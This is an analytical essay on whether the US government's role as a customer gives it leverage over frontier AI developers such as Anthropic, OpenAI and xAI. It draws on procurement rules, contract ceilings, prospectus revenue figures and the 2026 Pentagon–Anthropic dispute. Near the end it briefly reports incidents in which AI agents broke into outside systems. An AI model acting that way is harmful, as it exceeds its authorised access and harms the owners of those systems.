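# How much purchasing leverage governments hold over frontier AI developers

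## What purchasing leverage is and how governments buy AI

Purchasing leverage is the ability to change what a supplier does by offering purchases, attaching conditions to them or withdrawing them. Governments have long used it on shipbuilders and drug companies. The United States is now trying it on frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies publish usage policies that forbid some uses of their models, and governments want a say in those policies and in what the companies build.

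In January 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that Pentagon contracts for AI services include "any lawful use" language within 180 days. This language lets the government use a model for any legal purpose, regardless of the developer's own policy. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, traces the year's big procurement dispute to that order. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to give up its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government cut it off as a supplier. OpenAI, which is in much the same business, gave the opposite answer and announced its own deal within hours. Government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to the company's share prospectus, as reported in Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. Customers that small usually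 accept the terms on offer, but the government demanded new ones.

### How an agency gets a model

The simplest route is a contract between the agency and the developer. If the agency signs under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main rulebook for contracts, it can end the contract for its own convenience and order changes without the supplier's consent, powers that no private customer has. In return, the supplier gets a disputes process, but it is slow. As Tillipman explains, a contractor that objects normally has to keep working and seek relief afterwards, usually in money. A developer that thinks an agency is misusing its model might win compensation months later, but the agency would continue the disputed use in the meantime.

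Much of the Pentagon's frontier AI buying seems to run through prototype agreements instead, which lawyers call "other transactions" or OTs. Neither the FAR nor the disputes statute applies to them, so each side has only the rights it negotiated into the agreement, within the limits of federal law. This makes an OT fast to sign, but it also makes the wording matter far more in a dispute, because there are no default rules to settle it.

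Civilian agencies often buy through the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing office. GSA keeps a schedule, which is in effect a catalogue with pre-agreed terms and prices that any agency can order from. When xAI announced its Pentagon award, it also made its products available to federal agencies through the schedule, as Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025) reported. GSA also runs OneGov, a program of government-wide software deals through which several developers have offered their models at nominal prices.

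An agency can also get a model without dealing with its developer. If it already rents computing from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, it can add the model to that bill. This is a common way to buy AI. Anthropic made 47% of its 2025 sales, across all types of customer, through Amazon and Google, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Agencies can buy through resellers too. In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office listed an Army workspace that runs on software from a company called Ask Sage and gives headquarters staff access to many models (CDAO, 2025).

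Governments also buy AI through integrators, contractors that build a larger system and put someone else's model inside it. The most important one here is Palantir, whose Maven Smart System, a military data and targeting platform, carried Claude onto classified networks. The Pentagon's rights over Claude in that setting depend partly on a commercial agreement between Palantir and Anthropic, to which the Pentagon is not a party. Tillipman argues that a developer in this position has different leverage from one that holds the government contract itself. The government's leverage also differs, because it can press Palantir to replace the model but has no direct contract terms with the developer to renegotiate.

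Developers sell to the government through several routes at once. In 2025 Anthropic had a OneGov deal, a prototype agreement with the Pentagon, and a partnership under which Palantir helped it meet federal cloud-security rules, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic makes its pitch to DC*. So "the government stops buying" can mean anything from one office letting an agreement lapse to a presidential order that closes every route. Such an order is a much bigger threat, and one that a single contracting officer can't make.

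### What the July 2025 awards were worth

The best-known purchases are four Pentagon awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. CDAO announced them together on July 14, 2025, though OpenAI's had become public in June. The $200 million is a contract ceiling, the most the government can spend under each contract, though news reports often treat it as the price. Obligated spending, the amount the government has legally committed to pay, can be far lower. Breaking Defense (2025) pointed out that the awards add up to $800 million only if the Pentagon exercises every option, which it has no duty to do. The companies also have to compete for task orders, the individual jobs that bring in money, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025).

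A contract's ceiling is a poor guide to how much an agency will spend. In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) collected 1,743 federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the description. Agencies had obligated $7.2 billion against ceilings totaling $91.8 billion, or about eight cents on the dollar. The same calculation on their earlier batches gives 74 cents for contracts up to January 2022 and 15 cents for the next batch, so ceilings have been growing much faster than commitments. Some of that gap is due to age, since new contracts have had little time to draw money. The sample also includes any contractor whose contract description mentions AI, so the eight-cent figure does not apply directly to OpenAI or Anthropic.

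Even at the ceiling, the sums are modest. Tillipman describes Anthropic's award as a two-year agreement, so it could average at most $100 million a year. That is about 2% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, which Reuters puts at nearly $4.6 billion. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts revenue for the twelve months to September 2026 at $35 billion. The same $100 million is about 0.3% of that, roughly a seventh of the earlier share.

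The agreements covered more than money. The news site The Intercept sued for the contract papers and described more than 400 pages of them in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting", advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, join simulated crisis exercises and forecast the risks of coming models. In return, the agreements cleared them to receive resources that are hard to get elsewhere, including benchmark datasets for military tasks and briefings on missions and threats.

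The two sides also kept rewriting the agreements. Later versions added deliverables, which the government has redacted. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that OpenAI's two-year deal had reached an amendment numbered P00003 by early February 2026, and that a further version of February 27 extended it to classified networks. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over an extension of this kind. These amendments may matter more for leverage than the ceiling does, because a contract that promises little money and comes up for amendment every few months gives the buyer repeated chances to ask for new terms.

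### What each side stands to lose

The sociologist Richard Emerson gave the standard account of this kind of power in "Power-Dependence Relations" (1962). In his account, one party's power over another equals the second's dependence on the first. That dependence rises with how much the second party wants what the first controls, and falls with how easily it can get the same thing elsewhere.

The economist Albert Hirschman described something similar for trade between countries in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). He argued that a country gains influence over a trading partner if it could end their trade and doing so would hurt the partner more, through both lost income and the time and trouble of finding other markets. His main example was Germany in the 1930s, which bought a large share of the exports of Bulgaria and its neighbors, while they accounted for a small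 share of German trade. On revenue share alone, the Pentagon is in Bulgaria's position, because it accounts for a small share of Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue. If it has real leverage over either company, that leverage must come from the threat of some loss other than revenue.

A simple model helps to keep the losses apart. A developer complies with a demand when

C < p × (R + S + X)

- C is the cost of complying. It covers engineering work, staff who resign, customers who leave in protest, and legal exposure.
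- p is the chance that the government carries out its threat.
- R is the profit lost on government business. It is smaller than the revenue, which is itself usually smaller than the ceiling.
- S is the strategic value lost, such as the datasets, the briefings and a voice in how the military adopts AI.
- X is the spillover loss, the business that other customers take away because the government has turned against the supplier.

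For a company that is still bidding, R and S are what it stands to win, and the arithmetic is the same.

Every number in this example is invented. A developer earns $50 billion a year in gross profit from private customers and $0.1 billion from the government. It values the strategic side at $0.2 billion, and complying would cost it $0.4 billion.

| Invented case ($ billion) | p | R | S | X | p × (R + S + X) | Response if C = 0.4 |
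|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spillover | 50% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.15 | Refuse |
| 2% of private business lost | 50% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.65 | Comply |
| Same loss, threat probably a bluff | 20% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.26 | Refuse |

Without spillover, even a threat certain to be carried out would fail, because R and S total only $0.3 billion. With a 2% spillover, the developer gives in, and the government's own business makes up only $0.05 billion of the $0.65 billion at stake. Doubling R would barely change the total, while one more percentage point of spillover would add $0.5 billion to X and $0.25 billion to the total.

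Much therefore depends on X, which nobody can observe in advance. When the government moved against Anthropic, Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon*, judged the lost contract a minor blow and the reaction of other companies the larger worry. Hegseth had declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Peter Harrell, a former National Security Council official, replied that the law reaches only work on Pentagon contracts. X could be ruinous under Hegseth's reading but might be small under Harrell's. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that customers may delay or forgo purchases or ask for extra contractual protection, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The warning is weak evidence of X's size, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

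X can also be negative. Tillipman mentions that users boycotted OpenAI after its deal, which helped push Claude to the top of Apple's App Store, so OpenAI lost some customers by complying and Anthropic gained some by refusing.

Whether X counts as purchasing leverage in the strict sense depends on why customers leave, although the arithmetic is the same either way. It counts if they leave because they expect the government to stop buying from anyone who uses the product. If they leave because of a formal finding against the supplier, or because they fear an investigation, it doesn't count, since much of the pressure comes from coercive public power, meaning power that the state holds as a state and not as a customer.

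A government's threat to change suppliers is credible when its switching cost, meaning the money, time and capability it would lose by changing, is lower than the value it puts on the terms it wants. An agency that can quickly move to an equally good rival has a credible threat even over a minor clause. If the model is already part of live operations, the threat is credible only over terms the government values highly. The Washington Post reported, in an account that Tillipman cites, that commanders had become so dependent on Claude that the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready. The president's order to stop using Anthropic's products also included a six-month phase-out. Both suggest that the switching cost was high in early 2026, but the government went ahead anyway. Either it valued the terms very highly or it was considering how other suppliers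 would respond.

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon signed AI deals with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, to supply its internal portal, GenAI.mil (SiliconANGLE, *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic*, 2026). Each added supplier should lower the cost of switching away from any one of them, at least where their products can do the same work.

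Most disagreement about government leverage can be restated as disagreement about these quantities. People who think governments are too small a customer focus on R. Those who think government contracts are worth more to developers than the revenue they bring in focus on S and X, and those who think governments depend on the developers focus on the switching cost.

### Comply, resist, exit

A developer facing a demand can accept the government's terms, refuse them while trying to keep the government's business, or give up that business. The last two options roughly match those in Hirschman's later book, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), where people unhappy with an organization either complain or leave. He argued that complaints carry more weight when the person making them could plausibly leave.

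Google left Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, in 2018 after what Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) called a damaging internal fight. Anthropic resisted. In February its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's work with the military but said in the same statement that it "cannot in good conscience accede", words quoted in Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. OpenAI is the obvious example of compliance, but a slightly imperfect one, because it accepted use for any lawful purpose and also said that its agreement contained the limits Anthropic had wanted. Kahn found it unclear how both could be true. Companies can comply to different degrees, and signing an agreement doesn't by itself show how much a company gave up.

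A signature also does not show that the pressure was strong. A developer whose C is close to zero will comply with a weak threat, because it gives up almost nothing by agreeing. OpenAI and Anthropic may have faced similar losses for refusing but differed greatly in how much they minded the terms. Compliance is evidence of leverage only if there is some sign that the company would otherwise have done something else.

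The model leaves out a lot. It puts a price on everything, but some people will refuse a demand at any price. Setting C to infinity represents that refusal without explaining it. The model also treats each demand as a single event. A developer that gives way in February may face a larger demand at the next amendment, so the true cost of complying includes future concessions. A developer known to hold firm may face fewer demands.

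Threats can also hurt the government's reputation as a customer. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said that Hegseth's treatment of Anthropic sent a terrible message to any business considering work with the US government. If he is right, a threat that wins better terms from today's suppliers could leave the Pentagon with fewer bidders later, or with bidders who charge more for the risk.

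## The case that governments are too small a customer to dictate terms

A supplier with thousands of large customers can survive losing any one of them, and if its sales are growing fast, it will soon replace the lost revenue. On this view, a government that spends little on a developer's models has about as much say over the developer's usage policy as a mid-sized insurer would. It can ask for different terms, but if the developer refuses, the worst the developer faces is a canceled subscription.

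Anthropic is the best test of this view because it has published the most about its customers. Government agency contracts provide less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26. Financial Express reports from the same filing that no single customer provided more than 10% of revenue in the nine months to September 30, 2026, and that the five largest together provided about 25%. More than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, up from about 950 a year earlier. About 250 of them had each brought in at least $10 million.

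Anthropic's revenue for those nine months was $33.24 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. If the annual share held over those months, government contracts brought in less than $332 million, or 1% of that revenue. Mint, which carries the Reuters report on the 1% figure, doesn't say which year the figure describes. If it describes 2025, when revenue was $4.59 billion, the government total for that year was under $46 million.

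Even at the higher figure, many private customers matter more to Anthropic. The five largest spent an average of about $1.7 billion each over the nine months, at least five times the revenue from all the government contracts combined. About 40 million customers each spend less than $100,000 a year, and Sacra, a research firm, puts their share of the last twelve months' revenue at 26%. If one in twenty of them left, and those who left were average spenders, Anthropic would lose more revenue than if every government agency left.

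### How quickly growth replaces a lost contract

Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.96 billion. If the government accounted for one percent of that revenue, or about $170 million, growth at that pace would replace its business in about three days.

The third quarter was also disappointing, with growth falling to 47% from 144% in the second, according to *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı*, a report in the Turkish magazine Ekonomist. thezvi attributes the slowdown mostly to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals'. Fast growth is not guaranteed, but even at 5% a quarter, Anthropic would replace the government's business in under three weeks.

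The lost profit may be smaller still, because developers are short of the computing capacity they need to run their models. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity at a data center in Tennessee, according to Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto*. A developer in that position can sell whatever capacity an agency stops using to another buyer, so it loses little from a canceled contract. This argument is weaker for classified systems, where the developer may have spent money on security approvals and custom work that no private customer wants.

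Anthropic also has enough money to wait out a dispute with the Pentagon. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal, roughly 400 times the most that governments could have paid it over the preceding nine months. It has since listed on the Nasdaq, but other shareholders can't force it to end the dispute, because the co-founders' special share carries 50.1% of the vote.

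This argument is weaker if a government can also slow sales to private customers, because even a slight slowdown would endanger Anthropic's spending plan. The company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and $69.8 billion of that falls due within twelve months. Its revenue over the last twelve months was about half of that $69.8 billion. It can easily pay next year's bills from its cash, but the plan as a whole depends on growth continuing for years. A government that can only cancel its own contracts does not threaten the plan.

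### What the 1% may leave out

The reported figure covers "government agency contracts", but agencies also get Claude without a contract with Anthropic. Sales through cloud companies are the largest unknown. Financial Express reports that 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the marketplaces where Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell other companies' software alongside their own. When an agency buys Claude through Amazon, Anthropic might record the customer as the government or as a private company.

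Anthropic probably knows when a marketplace buyer is an agency. If three cloud companies share 48% of the revenue, at least one of them must handle 16% or more, yet Anthropic said that no customer exceeds 10%. Both statements can be true only if, for at least some of those sales, Anthropic counts the business that uses Claude as its customer, rather than the cloud company. It is less clear whether Anthropic includes the agency under "government agency contracts", since the agency's contract may be with Amazon.

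Suppose the government share excludes everything agencies buy through cloud marketplaces. If agencies made up 2% of marketplace sales, counting them would add about one percentage point to the government share and roughly double it. For governments to reach a tenth of Anthropic's revenue, agencies would have to make up nearly a fifth of its marketplace sales. That seems unlikely for a product whose main customers are businesses writing software.

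Sales through contractors are harder to classify as government or private revenue. Palantir's payments to Anthropic for the use of Claude in Maven are probably recorded as private revenue, even though the military is the user. Anthropic met federal security rules with help from FedStart, a Palantir program that charges software companies by usage, according to TBR's *Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir*, a market-research analysis. Sales made through FedStart could count as either kind of revenue.

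The published accounts also leave unclear whether "government" includes US states and foreign countries. If it doesn't, Anthropic's total exposure to governments is higher than 1%. This makes little difference to Washington's leverage, because the Pentagon can't threaten to withdraw what a British ministry or the state of California spends.

The year the 1% figure covers could matter more than any of these gaps. If it covers 2026, it is low partly because the president ordered agencies to drop Anthropic that February, and it is weak evidence of how much a developer on good terms with Washington could earn. If it covers 2025, it is much better evidence for the small-customer view, because Anthropic would then have earned less than $46 million from governments in a year when it had a Pentagon agreement, a OneGov deal and no quarrel with the administration.

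### Companies with more to lose

Other companies that sell AI to the government depend on it far more than Anthropic does.

| Company | Period | Government share of revenue | In dollars | Whose money it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Nine months to September 2026 | Under 1% | Under $332 million, if the annual share held | "Government agency contracts" |
| OpenAI | None | No audited figure published | Unknown | Unknown |
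| SpaceX, including xAI | 2025 | 20.9% | About $3.9 billion | US federal government |
| Palantir | 2025 | About 53.7% | $2.4 billion | US and foreign governments |
| Lockheed Martin | 2024 | 73% | About $52 billion | US government, including subcontracts |

The Lockheed Martin row comes from the arms maker's annual report and shows a supplier with few alternatives to the US government. Its remaining sales are nearly all to foreign governments, and many of those need Washington's approval. The Palantir figures come from TBR. Palantir has a large private business, but it would lose about half its revenue without its government customers. If the Pentagon told either company to change a product, it would have much more leverage than it had when it made its demand of Anthropic.

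No comparable figure exists for OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s IPO plans mean for the future* (2026) reported that the company filed confidentially for a share listing in June 2026. OpenAI had still not published a prospectus by early November. TBR's rough estimate is that the company's best-known government contract, with the Pentagon, accounts for 0.8% of its annual revenue. TBR divides the contract's $200 million ceiling by a run rate of $25 billion, a rumored figure from early 2026. OpenAI's own figure from March, $2 billion a month, gives much the same result. Both calculations assume that the Pentagon spends the whole $200 million within a year, so the real share could well be lower.

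That is an estimate for one contract, and OpenAI has others. It sells a government version of ChatGPT, supplies the Pentagon's internal portal and recently began selling to defense agencies through Amazon's cloud. TBR still describes all this government business as a small portion of OpenAI's revenue, which is consistent with the contract estimate but is not an audited figure.

### When the parent company has more at stake than its AI unit

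xAI, which makes the Grok models, was a separate company when it won its Pentagon award in July 2025. It is now part of SpaceX, which changes its position a good deal. SpaceX published its own prospectus in May 2026. The US government provided 20.9% of its 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion, and no other customer passed 10%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *One Number From SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Disclosures Reveals Just How Fragile This Business* (2026). That comes to about $3.9 billion.

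SpaceX's whole AI division, which includes the social network X as well as Grok, had revenue of $3.2 billion that year, according to the blog post *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026). SpaceX therefore earned more from the federal government than its AI division earned from all its customers. Most of the government's money presumably went on rockets and satellites. *One-Fifth of SpaceX Revenue Comes From Uncle Sam* (Phillips, 2026) names NASA, the Pentagon, GSA and intelligence agencies as the main federal buyers, and lists AI products among their purchases after launches, spacecraft and satellite deployment. SpaceX has also been developing a classified satellite network with the National Reconnaissance Office, the US spy-satellite agency, according to Hindustan Times' *The Secrets Revealed in SpaceX’s IPO Filing*.

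If xAI were still independent, the Pentagon could press for a change in Grok's terms by threatening a contract with a ceiling of $200 million. But xAI is now part of SpaceX, which took about twenty times that from federal agencies in 2025 alone. SpaceX told investors that the government can "declare us ineligible to receive new contracts", which could put all of that business at risk, well beyond the product in dispute. Grok's managers might want to refuse a demand, but the people who run the rocket business would have strong reasons to overrule them.

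The government's share of SpaceX's revenue fell from 25.2% in 2023 to 24.2% in 2024 and 20.9% in 2025. Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026) points out that the revenue totals include the past results of xAI and X. The percentages therefore understate how much the older space and satellite business depends on the government. If nearly all the federal money was for space and satellite services, the 2025 share would be about 25% without the AI division's revenue.

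Even when a government accounts for a large share of a company's business, the company may not do what it wants. SpaceX warned investors that it might put its own plans for data centers in orbit ahead of new government work, according to Semafor. Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the company also warned that some customers may see it as too close to the US government or military, which could put off foreign governments and commercial buyers. A company can therefore risk a lot by pleasing the government as well as by refusing it.

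The federal share of Google's and Microsoft's revenue is harder to judge. US accounting rules require a listed company to disclose any customer that provides 10% or more of its revenue, and they treat the whole federal government as one customer. Neither Microsoft nor Google's parent, Alphabet, reports such a customer, so the federal government must provide less than 10% of each company's revenue. Federal sales below that threshold could still be large. Alphabet's revenue in 2024 was about $350 billion, so each percentage point is worth about $3.5 billion, nearly as much as SpaceX's entire federal business.

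Google also sells cloud computing to the federal government. In 2022 the Pentagon set up the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a contract worth up to $9 billion, for Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle to compete over. The four companies share that ceiling, but it is 45 times the ceiling of Google's AI award. The AI award is probably the smallest federal contract Google's executives consider when they decide how to answer a demand about the Gemini models.

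### The size of the federal AI budget

TBR calls the federal government the largest single buyer of IT services in the world and estimates its IT spending at close to $130 billion for what appears to be the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. That is nearly four times Anthropic's revenue over the last twelve months.

Very little government IT spending is labeled as AI. Denford and colleagues counted $7.2 billion in AI obligations in a set of contracts covering 31 months, which comes to about $2.8 billion a year, or around 2% of the IT total. The comparison is loose, because the AI figure is a sum of legal commitments, while the IT total is an estimate of a year's spending. The AI figure also leaves out models that agencies buy as part of a larger cloud or software contract.

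The gap is still wide after allowing for these problems. If all of that AI money had gone to Anthropic, it would have made up about 8% of the company's revenue over the last twelve months, or about 4% of revenue at its third-quarter pace. In practice, several frontier developers and hundreds of other contractors share the money.

The best reply to the small-customer view on its own terms is that the government could become a larger customer. If agencies moved a twentieth of the IT budget to frontier models, they would spend $6.5 billion a year, and a developer that had quarreled with Washington would feel the loss of its share. But developers' private sales are growing too. TBR expects the Pentagon's IT spending, the fastest-growing part of the federal total, to rise about 5% in a year, while Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in a single slow quarter. For the government to become a more important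 customer, AI's share of its technology budget would have to grow faster than AI's share of everyone else's.

### What revenue share does not measure

The small-customer view is right about the size of the direct loss, at least for Anthropic and probably for OpenAI. But in the inequality C < p × (R + S + X), the government share of revenue measures only R, the direct loss. It doesn't measure S, the strategic value of the work, or X, the spillover loss, which would come out of the other 99% of revenue.

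If government hostility drove away just over 1% of Anthropic's private business, the company would lose as much revenue as it would by losing its government contracts. Anthropic's executives told a court in early 2026 that the Pentagon's blacklisting could cut that year's revenue by multiple billions of dollars, and TBR reasons that most of a loss that large would have to come from other customers. The executives had reason to estimate high because they were asking the court for protection, and Anthropic's revenue kept growing after its exclusion. Even so, the loss they described was many times larger than the contract.

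Having thousands of customers protects a supplier only if those customers make their decisions separately. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the Pentagon, and sales through their marketplaces make up nearly half of Anthropic's revenue. If the government persuaded all three to stop carrying Claude, Anthropic could lose far more revenue than agencies have ever spent on Claude.

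## The case that government business is worth more than it pays

Several developers have sold their models to US agencies for a dollar or less, perhaps because a government customer brings benefits beyond contract revenue. These include a security approval that private buyers trust, problems that no other customer can supply, a hearing on regulation, faster permits and a reputation as a national champion. A developer that falls out with the government could lose all of these at once. If this explanation is right, S, the strategic value in the inequality, would be many times larger than R, and a government could have substantial leverage over a developer even if it accounted for little of the developer's revenue.

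A benefit creates purchasing leverage only if the developer values it and the government can take it away by stopping its purchases. If a company can get the same benefit without selling to the government, the government may still have power over that company, but not as a customer.

### Security approval

A cloud service normally has to pass FedRAMP, the government's security review program, before a federal agency uses it. A bank considering the same service has to ask many of the same questions, such as who can see its data and how the supplier handles a breach. If the bank can rely on the government's review, its own review is shorter and the developer makes the sale sooner. The same would apply to hospitals and insurers.

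In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that ChatGPT Enterprise and its developer platform had received FedRAMP approval at the Moderate level, the middle of three. The announcement is entirely about agencies, which can reuse the security evidence instead of starting from scratch. OpenAI did not claim that the approval would help it sell to banks.

Other people have made that claim for the developers. Shadid (2025) argued in *Why Are So Many Companies Selling AI Products to the U.S. Government* that government use gives Anthropic and Google "an official seal of approval", but he was inferring their motives from the low prices. Tony Samp, a lobbyist whose clients include OpenAI, came closer to speaking for a developer when he called the government "a public validator of new technology approaches" as well as a huge potential customer (PYMNTS, *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts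 to DC*, 2025). However, his living depends on companies thinking that Washington matters.

The government can make approval easier. FedRAMP keeps a list of AI services that it moves through a priority track, with ChatGPT Enterprise listed first. Companies on the track get extra help before they apply and face no submission deadline. But once a product has passed, a bank can learn just as much from the review even if agencies stop buying the product. Government endorsement also doesn't seem essential for private sales. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic rose about twelvefold in the year to September 2026, even though the president had banned its products from federal agencies for seven of those months.

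### Classified problems and feedback

Military and intelligence agencies have tasks that no private customer has, along with the data to check whether a model does them well. A developer that works on those tasks can find and fix its models' weaknesses before a rival does. The datasets and briefings in the July 2025 agreements are direct evidence that the Pentagon offered this kind of help, but not that it improved any model.

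This benefit depends on sales more than the others do, since an agency has little reason to brief a company it doesn't employ. It also takes a long time to rebuild. SpaceX told investors in its amended prospectus, the *S-1/A*, that getting security clearances for staff and buildings is a "lengthy and uncertain process". Without clearances, it might be unable to bid on classified programs and could lose those it already has. A frontier developer that let its clearances lapse would presumably face the same wait.

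### A voice in policy

Besides government contracts, frontier developers want a say in export controls and in whether they may train on copyrighted work. Many also want preemption, a federal law that would override state AI laws. Officials might be more receptive to a supplier on these issues because they already use its product and know its staff.

OpenAI has openly proposed something like this exchange. In March 2025 it asked for regulatory relief in return for collaborating with the government, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026). Collaboration can mean things other than sales, though, such as sharing test results.

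OpenAI's lobbying in 2026 is some evidence against the idea that government contracts give a company influence over policy, since such a company should need to lobby less. OpenAI kept its Pentagon business and still nearly doubled its lobbying spending in the first half of the year, to $2.22 million, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). Anthropic nearly tripled its own, to $3.53 million. Both then spent record amounts in the third quarter, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI, as Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reported. Over the nine months, Anthropic spent about 50% more than OpenAI. It may have been paying for access that its contracts used to provide, or it may just have had more trouble to deal with.

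### Power and data-center permits

Official help in opening data centers sooner could be worth more money than any of the other benefits. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity, which gives a rough idea of the scale. If a friendly official got a data center of that size open one month early, the developer would still have to pay to build and run it. But if even a sixth of the month's value, about $208 million, were left after those costs, the developer would gain more than the $200 million ceiling of a Pentagon award.

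Developers want the help. Anthropic told Congress that it lobbied on energy infrastructure and permitting in early 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In the same quarter, OpenAI paid the law firm Akin Gump $80,000 to lobby on issues that included data centers, according to the watchdog group Revolving Door Project. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Lobbying Hires Show Industry's All-Out Influence Approach* (2026) linked OpenAI's new in-house lobbyists to fights over data centers and energy use.

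None of this shows that a developer got a permit faster because it sold to the government. The Pentagon and GSA buy the models but don't decide most of what a data center needs. States, local authorities and utilities control much of the land use, power supply and grid connection. For a federal contract to help, a senior official, probably in the White House, would have to link it to the developer's data center needs.

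### A reputation as a national champion

A national champion is a company that a government treats as an asset to the country and therefore protects. Developers have good reason to present themselves this way. An administration that believes it needs a company to stay ahead of China will be slower to regulate it, and investors may see the company as less risky. Military contracts make a developer's claim to be a national champion more believable.

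But a company can make the argument without selling anything. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, used it against New York's AI safety bill, saying the bill would help China win the race for AI leadership. Lau, Tolentino and Lennett (2025), in *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the fund's money at more than $100 million. An affiliated group announced a $10 million advertising campaign for preemption.

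The label can also put buyers off. SpaceX has warned that some customers may think it too close to the US military. The same risk applies to any developer that markets itself as a national asset, especially one that wants to sell to foreign governments.

### What the companies told investors

Company prospectuses are the best source of direct evidence because executives can face lawsuits for misleading investors, though fear of lawsuits also leads them to list remote risks.

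SpaceX told investors that its ability to keep and win business would suffer if it failed to maintain relationships with US agencies, which is an ordinary warning for a contractor. More unusually, it added that putting its orbital data centers ahead of new government work could "impact our relationship with regulators". This means a large federal supplier sees a risk that it might lose goodwill at the agencies that regulate it if it turns down government work. The warning is about rockets, not AI models, and it also covers launches for private customers. But xAI is part of SpaceX, so whoever negotiates Grok's terms has to consider the same regulators.

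Anthropic described a different chain of events. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic tells IPO investors it could be targeted over its AI safety*, the company warned that its public positions had drawn criticism from "influential political figures" and might bring investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts or staff visas. On this account, lost contracts would be one result of Anthropic's statements about AI safety. The company also said it expects to keep speaking out.

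In the report carried by Mint, Reuters judged Anthropic's warning broader than SpaceX's because the harm could reach commercial customers and partners. That supports the claim that good relations with Washington are worth more than the contracts, but it doesn't show that the contracts keep those relations good.

### The White House Accord as a test

On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with Brockman for OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It calls on companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up internal safety controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The signatories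 also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which might one day become law, according to the accord. Signing therefore gave the companies the kind of influence over policy that government contracts are supposed to bring.

Anthropic's case suggests that contracts did not buy that voice. In February Trump wrote that the government "will not do business with them again", the Washington Examiner reported. By mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). Trump attacked Amodei online in September. Amodei still had dinner with Trump on the Sunday before the signing, and signed alongside his rivals that Tuesday.

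Some large government suppliers attended the meeting but didn't sign. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists Microsoft's chief executive, two Palantir executives and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, among the attendees who didn't sign. Palantir may have stayed out because it is not a frontier developer, although Nvidia, which mainly makes chips, did sign. Selling a lot to the government was neither necessary nor sufficient for being one of the six signatories.

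Anthropic probably got its place in the pact because of what it builds. The White House was responding to a run of incidents in which AI agents had broken into outside systems, and a pact on frontier safety would have looked odd without one of the leading developers. Amodei also gave up little by signing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls him the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development, and he told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Because he was agreeing to less than he wanted, his signature is weak evidence of government pressure.

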